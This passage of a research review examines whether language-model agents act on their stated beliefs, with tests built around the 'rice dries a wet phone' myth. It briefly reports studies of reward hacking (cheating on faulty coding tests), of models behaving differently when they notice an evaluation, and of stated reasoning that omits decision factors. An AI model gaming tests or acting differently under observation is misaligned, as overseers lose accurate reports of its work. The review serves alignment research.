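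Some of the fall in the gap may come from how the researchers measured it. If the estimated belief is spread over many cells, the average values of the four moves become more alike, so a poor move loses less value. The inferred values were also rough, predicting 29% of the model's moves in new states before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with about 25% for guessing. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale.

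The model's reports are more direct evidence. In three decisions, it tried to walk into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. These cases come from a small set that the researchers chose mainly for its failures, so they show that this can happen but not how often. The question may also have led the model to detect a wall it had missed when choosing its move.

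While the model reasoned, Okcu and colleagues also tracked its preferred move and asked it six questions about its current surroundings. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but any of the six answers changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 switches from a good move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. Those 66 switches could be failures to act on known facts or the result of poor planning, since an agent can know that there is no wall to its left without knowing whether left is the shortest way to the key. The three wall cases are clearer because a single fact was enough to rule out the move.

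The written reasoning strongly affected the action. The researchers added a sentence stating that the model's second-choice move was correct. This changed the model's preferred move in every case where it had given its eventual move less than a 70% chance, and in 62.5% of cases where it had given that move at least a 95% chance. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. A folk saying that appears in an agent's reasoning might influence its plan in the same way, regardless of how the model would answer a quiz question about it.

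### Why the results disagree

Stronger models seem to be more consistent. Smolin and Wilder gave all their models the same prompts, and the results broadly improved with general ability. Their models included the small gpt-oss-20b and two versions of GPT-5.6, which were among the strongest and are much newer than GPT-4o. Ability doesn't explain everything, though, because Pal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. The betting, diagnosis, hidden-belief and maze studies also have no models in common, so it is hard to separate the effect of the model from that of the test.

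The measures also differ in how strict they are. Suppose a model should accept a bet whenever its stated probability is above 33%, but accepts only above 60%. Every bet it accepts has a higher stated probability than every bet it refuses, so it could have perfect concordance and would pass the monotonicity test. But it would refuse every bet between 33% and 60%, which is inconsistent with its stated beliefs, and would score badly on a measure of how far its bets were from the best ones. This difference between the measures matters more for weaker models, because the strongest models mostly used thresholds close to the right ones.

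The tasks also make different demands. In the diagnosis and Werewolf tasks, the model makes one choice, and the prompt contains the evidence and specifies which fact is uncertain. The Metaculus bets also require the model to compare its forecast with a price, and the maze requires a series of moves that depend on each other. Agents' work is usually more like the maze, and nobody asks them about each relevant fact just before they act. Smolin and Wilder say their result still needs testing beyond single decisions.

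For now, a capable model's stated belief is probably a good guide to a single choice that depends on that belief. There is much less evidence that this holds for a long plan.

### An agent that passes and still uses rice

The beliefs in these studies are about a particular patient, player, event or position in a maze. A myth such as the rice story is a general claim about what an action does, and the tests can miss it completely. For example, the agent in the repair shop uses rice more often as the stated chance of water rises, so it passes the monotonicity test, and it can also meet the sufficiency condition. But rice is a poor way to dry a phone. The agent's mistake is giving 5 points to putting a wet phone in rice, which the tests don't detect because they allow the agent to value its actions in any way. They would confirm that it acts on its belief about the water without revealing that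 it is wrong about rice.

Asking the agent how likely rice is to work doesn't solve the problem. If whether rice works is the same for every phone, the agent's choices can't add any information about it, so the agent meets the sufficiency condition automatically. The test would be informative only if it included many remedies, some that work and some that don't. Researchers could then check whether the agent's choices distinguish the good remedies from the bad ones better than its answers do.

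An agent may also use rice while doubting that it works. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 5% chance that rice will save a $400 phone that would otherwise be lost, and the rice costs $2. The expected benefit is $20, so the agent could reasonably buy the rice even though it thinks the rice will probably fail. The purchase would still be a mistake if the agent ignored a better option, such as leaving the phone in the open air. To interpret the purchase, a researcher would need to know which alternatives the agent considered and what it thought each would cost.

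A correct quiz answer is therefore some evidence about behavior, especially for a strong model. If such a model answers that rice doesn't help a wet phone, it will probably also answer no to "Should I put my phone in rice?" The quiz answer is weaker evidence about what the model will do when a request doesn't mention rice.

Showing that a belief drives behavior requires changing the belief and checking whether the behavior changes too. Models with implanted false beliefs used them in practical tasks. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers shifted Gemma 3 27B's internal confidence from low to high, and the rate at which it declined to answer fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. A similar test for the rice myth would be to change what the agent believes about rice and see whether it still buys any.

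## How to test which causal beliefs drive a plan

The most direct test would compare two copies of an agent that differ only in whether they believe the myth about rice, on a task that doesn't mention rice. If the copy that believes the myth buys rice more often, the belief is affecting its plans. Most of the work is making sure that nothing else differs between the copies.

### Claims that change the plan

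A claim is useful for this test only if believing it would change what a sensible agent does. For example, an agent that believes rice dries phones would plan to buy rice, but believing that handwriting reveals personality wouldn't change most plans.

The best steps to look for in a plan are those that only the claim recommends. Many cooks sear meat "to seal in juices". Searing doesn't do this, but it browns the surface and improves the flavor, so cooks who know the claim is false will often sear too. The timing of the searing would be more informative, because a seal would have to form before the meat roasts, whereas browning can come at the end.

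To compare kinds of text, researchers could build sets of four claims that are similarly familiar and take similar effort to act on.

| Kind of claim | Claim | Request | Step to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception | Rice dries out a wet phone | "My phone fell in the sink. Get it working again." | Put the phone in rice |
| Joke | Glue keeps cheese on a pizza | "The cheese slid off my last pizza. Plan tonight's." | Add glue to the sauce |
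| Folk remedy that works | A ripe banana in the bag softens avocados | "I'm making guacamole on Saturday and my avocados are hard." | Bag them with a banana |
| Established fact | Salt melts ice | "My front steps have frozen over and guests arrive at six." | Spread salt |

The test includes true claims to detect an agent that avoids anything that sounds like a household tip. Such an agent would do well on the rice and glue tasks but fail to ripen the avocados.

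Real claims can't be matched perfectly across genres. Putting glue on pizza is much more absurd than drying a phone in rice, and it has been in the news, so an agent that avoids glue may be responding to the absurdity or the publicity rather than to the fact that it's a joke. To separate these effects, researchers could invent a claim, such as that a cork in a toolbox stops the tools from rusting. They would train one copy of a model on the claim as sincere advice, and others on the same claim as satire, a family custom or a laboratory report. Each copy would then plan how to store tools over a damp winter. This would isolate the effect of genre, while the sets of real claims would show how agents handle myths that people repeat.

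### Requests that don't give the claim away

The request should not name the claim being tested, because naming a myth prompts models to reject it. It should also avoid hinting at the claim, which is harder. One task in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested the false claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas by asking for a travel itinerary for Canada's capital that took climate, terrain and altitude into account. Visitors to Ottawa rarely ask about altitude, so the request hinted at the false claim. A cleaner test would ask only for the itinerary and check whether it included a day to adjust to thin air.

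A request can also be too remote from the claim for the model to apply it. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, Apollo Research, 2026) reports that models could often recall an implanted claim when asked, but that it had no effect on their reasoning or actions in later tasks. For example, a model that had read that European regulators prefer defensive programming might not apply this when reorganizing a company's code. Models used the claim more when the training documents were rewritten to resemble the task.

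Writing documents to resemble the test suits experimenters who need a model to act on a claim, but it would spoil a test of ordinary planning. An agent that knows a myth but never applies it can't harm anyone's phone by following it, and such documents would hide the fact that the agent doesn't ordinarily apply the myth.

Researchers would run each request many times, because an agent's plans vary. They would ask the agent to state its belief in a separate conversation, as Yamin and colleagues did. They could also copy the planning conversation once the plan is finished and ask in the copy, in case the agent's stated belief changed while it was working.

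Researchers would then score the steps in the plan and ignore the commentary. If an agent mentions that some people swear by rice for drying a wet phone, but its plan is to leave the phone by an open window, the plan would not count as using rice. A plan that orders two kilos of rice would count, even if the agent explains why rice is useless. Researchers should write the scoring rules before anyone reads the plans, and include a rule for agents that order rice for another reason, such as dinner.

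### The effect of a belief on a step

The quantity to measure is the difference that the belief makes to how often the step appears:

E = P(step | do(agent believes the myth)) − P(step | do(agent believes the truth))

The *do* again means an intervention: researchers set the agent's belief instead of looking for agents that already hold it. Comparing existing models would mix the effect of the belief with the effects of everything else that differs between them, such as general ability.

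The figures in this table are invented.

| Step | Plans with the step if the agent believes the myth | Plans with the step if it believes the truth | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searing meat "to seal in juices" | 62 of 100 | 58 of 100 | 0.04 |
| Putting a wet phone in rice | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.35 |

The agent sears meat in most plans whether or not it believes that searing seals in juices, so the step mostly reflects habit or taste. Treating searing as evidence that the agent acted on the myth would be wrong for nearly all of those plans. By contrast, the agent's belief about rice accounts for most of the plans that use rice.

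A hundred plans per copy give only a rough estimate. The 95% margin of error is about 0.14 for searing and 0.11 for rice, so the searing effect could be zero or modest, while the rice effect is clearly above zero. Halving the margins would take four times as many plans.

E describes what the belief would do to the agent's plans, but not whether the agent already holds it. To find that out, researchers also need the rate for an unaltered copy. If the unaltered copy uses rice in 6 of 100 plans, it behaves much like the copy that believes the truth. The myth would then matter mainly if something, such as a retrieved web page, persuaded the agent of it. If it uses rice in 33 of 100 plans, it is much closer to the copy that believes the myth:

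(0.33 − 0.05) / (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.8

This figure shows where the unaltered agent's rate falls between the rates of the two altered copies, not the probability that the agent believes the myth. It is useless for searing, where the difference between the copies, which is the denominator, is mostly noise. The unaltered rate could also fall outside the range. If the unaltered agent used rice in 60 of 100 plans, more than either altered copy, then setting the belief probably changed something else, perhaps by making both copies reason more carefully about rice.

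The final comparison is between the unaltered agent's plans and its stated belief. If it uses rice in 33 plans but says in its separate conversation that rice doesn't help, it would be rejecting the myth in words while planning much as a believer would, which is the failure that a quiz can't detect.

### Setting the belief without changing anything else

The easiest way to set a belief is to state it in the prompt, but an agent may then act on it only because it treats the statement as an instruction. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, the small model Qwen3-8B almost always cited the prompt as its source when it went along with a false claim stated there. The researchers tried to make the model treat such claims more like beliefs by training it on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by a prompt that stated the claim. On simple questions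 about new claims, the share of answers that followed the claim without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%.

The same approach worked less well on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. It followed about 90% of the claims but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases, so it was mostly just following the prompt. The researchers also rewarded Qwen3-8B for not mentioning the prompt, and they acknowledge that this could teach a model to stop mentioning it without changing what the model believes.

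Researchers could measure obedience with an absurd claim, such as telling another copy of the agent that moonlight dries phones. If that copy leaves the phone on a moonlit windowsill as often as the first copy uses rice, the agent is probably following the prompts as instructions.

Synthetic document finetuning avoids this problem because the prompt no longer mentions the claim, but the training can damage the model. Højmark and Scheurer report that one of their models, gpt-oss-120b, trailed off into gibberish in 2% to 10% of its responses. Scores on general tests fell too. A damaged agent might plan differently for reasons unrelated to the rice myth, so researchers should train both copies on equal amounts of similar text, one set supporting the myth and the other supporting the truth.

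Training can also add a belief without removing what was there before. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model then passed the usual tests of belief by approving of reward hacking, applying the idea in related tasks and defending it in debate.

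Next, the researchers rewarded the model for cheating on coding problems with faulty tests. If it had absorbed the idea that this cheating was acceptable, learning to cheat shouldn't have led to wider misbehavior. But its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. Telling the model in a training prompt that the cheating was acceptable did prevent the wider misbehavior.

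Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents could form new associations but not reliably override old ones. In a test of this idea, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did lead models that later cheated to adopt those views. Beliefs about what is acceptable differ in kind from beliefs about what dries a phone, but a copy trained on documents against using rice might still associate wet phones with rice and keep buying rice. E would then understate the effect of the myth because its second term would be too high.

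The remaining option is to edit the model's activations while it works. In activation steering, researchers add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations to push the model toward an idea. The vector may make the agent write "rice" without changing what it believes about drying. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) describes a way to tell whether an edit changes the information a model computes from or only what it writes. The researchers trained models to track a hidden value through a series of moves, then changed the value inside the network without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the main model applied the next move to the edited value 80% and 91% of the time. With comparable edits in random directions, it did so about 2% of the time.

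With ordinary steering, by contrast, the effective vectors were 77 times as large as the changes that occur naturally when a model puts verbs in the past tense, and 26 times as large as those that occur when it translates words into Spanish. Vectors of natural size did little. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that vectors pointing in noticeably different directions can produce the same behavior, so producing a behavior with a vector doesn't show what the model normally uses.

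Researchers could adapt the method used by Shih and colleagues to test the belief about rice. After the edit, they would change the situation, for example by telling the agent that the shop has no rice. If the agent believes that absorbent materials dry phones, it should look for oats or silica gel. If the edit only made it more likely to say "rice", it might try another shop or recommend rice for a phone that was never wet.

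Editing activations may also fail to change the agent's behavior. In the maze experiment, Okcu and colleagues had little control over the agent's moves when they edited activations, even ones that clearly encoded its position. Each method has its own problems, so similar values of E from two or three methods would be much better evidence than a large value from one.

### What the written reasoning reveals

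It would be easier to read the agent's reasoning before it orders the rice. Many models write out their reasoning, but it often leaves out what influenced the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used a design close to the one for measuring E. They gave seven models pairs of job, loan or university applications that differed in one respect, and looked for differences that changed decisions but were missing from the stated reasons.

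One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, describing the same debts as manageable. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. The models did cite many other factors that the researchers tested, so their reasoning gave some information, but a factor could affect a decision without being mentioned.

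Other experiments plant a hint to the answer in a question and check whether the model reports using it. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models did so less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). The rate can depend heavily on the kind of hint. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, described in *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A folk remedy that the agent treats as good advice would be more like a helpful hint.

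*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and that a model may mention a hint in a final check even though it had no influence. Searching an agent's reasoning for the word "rice" could therefore miss a belief that shaped the plan or flag one that didn't.

Models sometimes seem to make a decision before they reason about it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether two small reasoning models would use a software tool. A simple classifier could predict the choice from activations recorded before the models wrote anything. Given one case where a model used the tool and one where it didn't, the classifier rated tool use as more likely in the first case more than 90% of the time. Steering the models toward or away from using a tool reversed up to 79% of the decisions,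 depending on the model and test.

The models' written reasoning often justified the reversal. When asked to play "Baby Shark", one model originally replied that it couldn't because its only tool set the volume. After steering, it wrote that the user wanted the song and the volume tool was available, so the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

The opposite pattern appears when a task requires working something out. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave agents files to move while background events locked and unlocked them. Each event named a file but not its new status, so the agent had to keep track of which files were locked. Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete locked files in 22.8% of its attempts when it didn't reason and in about 2% when it did. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with reasoning from a history in which one file's status was different,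 the agent acted on the replacement instead of its own history, so the reasoning text was clearly driving the action.

The maze falls somewhere between these cases. The agent typically settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning. When it also wrote down its choice, it almost always did so later, by a median of 523 tokens.

Deciding to put a wet phone in rice takes no calculation, so it is probably more like choosing a tool than tracking locked files. The agent could choose rice immediately and then write a plausible justification. Its written reasoning can still suggest which beliefs to test. Researchers can also delete a sentence about rice absorbing water from that reasoning and check whether the agent still orders rice.

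### Reading beliefs from choices between goals

A mathematical result offers another way to infer an agent's causal beliefs without asking about them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict what its actions do. They also showed how to recover these predictions, which they call a world model, from the agent's choices.

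The method is to give the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose it must put ten wet phones in rice, one after another. It can aim for "at most *k* recover" or "more than *k* recover", and its first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent picks the more likely goal. If it picks "more than 5" over "at most 5", but "at most 6" over "more than 6", its choices imply that it expects a recovery rate of around 60%. Repeating the test with phones left in the open air would show whether the agent expects more phones to recover in rice.

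The proof makes several assumptions. The world has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for goals with up to *n* steps. If P is the true probability of an outcome and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then:

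|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an outcome with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and at most 0.075 if it can handle 101. Longer plans therefore require better predictions. Richens and colleagues also proved that no such guarantee exists for an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, because it can choose the best action without knowing how likely the result is.

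The theorem recovers the true probabilities, so it is less useful for finding myths than it first appears. Suppose an agent expects 80% of phones put in rice to recover, when the real figure is 60%. Offered a choice between "at most 7" and "more than 7" recoveries out of ten, it picks "more than 7", which happens 17% of the time. "At most 7" happens 83% of the time. The agent's chance of success is only a fifth of the best possible, so δ would have to be at least 0.8. An agent with a serious misconception about rice is therefore not competent enough for the theorem to give a tight bound.

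Richens and colleagues describe a variation that is better suited to myths. If the agent's choices are nearly the best ones *according to its own world model*, the same method recovers that model, including its false beliefs. But this assumes that all the agent's choices are based on a single set of predictions, which is much of what a test of its beliefs has to establish. The models that bet against their own forecasts give some reason to doubt that assumption.

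Language-model agents may fail the other assumptions too. They rarely see the whole situation, and their choices vary from run to run. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, with a looser bound for agents that choose at random, and shows that a smaller range of goals is enough. The theorem also requires every state to be reachable, which is harder to satisfy in a kitchen, where a corroded phone stays corroded. And no one has shown that language models perform near-optimally on long chains of household goals.

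The method can still work when its assumptions don't hold. In an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate predictions from agents that failed some goals completely. Folk remedies also pose a practical problem, because asking an agent to choose between goals about phones in rice names the remedy and may prompt the agent to debunk it, which the planning requests avoid.

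### Customs, recognized tests and judging errors

E measures a belief's influence on a plan but not the harm it causes. Putting a wet phone in rice wastes a little money and perhaps some time, whereas putting butter on a burn can delay proper cooling. An E of 0.02 for butter might therefore deserve more attention than an E of 0.35 for rice. To estimate the damage, researchers would combine how often the unaltered agent includes the step with how much worse the step is than the best alternative.

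Some users want to follow a custom for its own sake. If someone asks for a New Year's dinner with lentils for luck, the agent should buy lentils whatever it believes about luck. Both copies would buy them, so E would correctly be near zero, but someone who saw only the unaltered agent's high rate could mistake it for superstition. Requests should therefore state a practical aim, such as getting the phone working, and not suggest that the user hopes for a traditional remedy.

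An agent may also notice that it is being tested and plan more carefully than usual, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to study this. If noticing the test lowers the use of rice equally in both altered copies, E doesn't change, but the unaltered rate would still be too low. Mixing the test requests into a long run of ordinary errands, with realistic prices and delivery times, would make them harder to recognize as tests.

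Software can count orders for rice, but written plans usually need a judge, often another language model. Slocum and colleagues left out answers that their judge found ambiguous. A test of plans should include vague plans in the total, because leaving them out can badly distort the rate. If 10 plans use rice, 10 clearly avoid it and 80 are vague, the rate of using rice is 50% without the vague plans and 10% with them.

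Judging errors usually shrink the effect. If the judge misses a share *m* of the plans that use rice, and wrongly finds rice in a share *f* of the others, then:

Measured E = (1 − m − f) × true E

With *m* at 10% and *f* at 5%, a true effect of 0.35 would appear as about 0.30. The formula holds only if the judge makes the same errors for both copies. A judge that reads an agent's praise of rice might assume the plan uses rice, which would inflate the measured effect instead. The judge should see only the plan's steps, with no commentary or sign of which copy wrote them, and people should check a sample from each copy.
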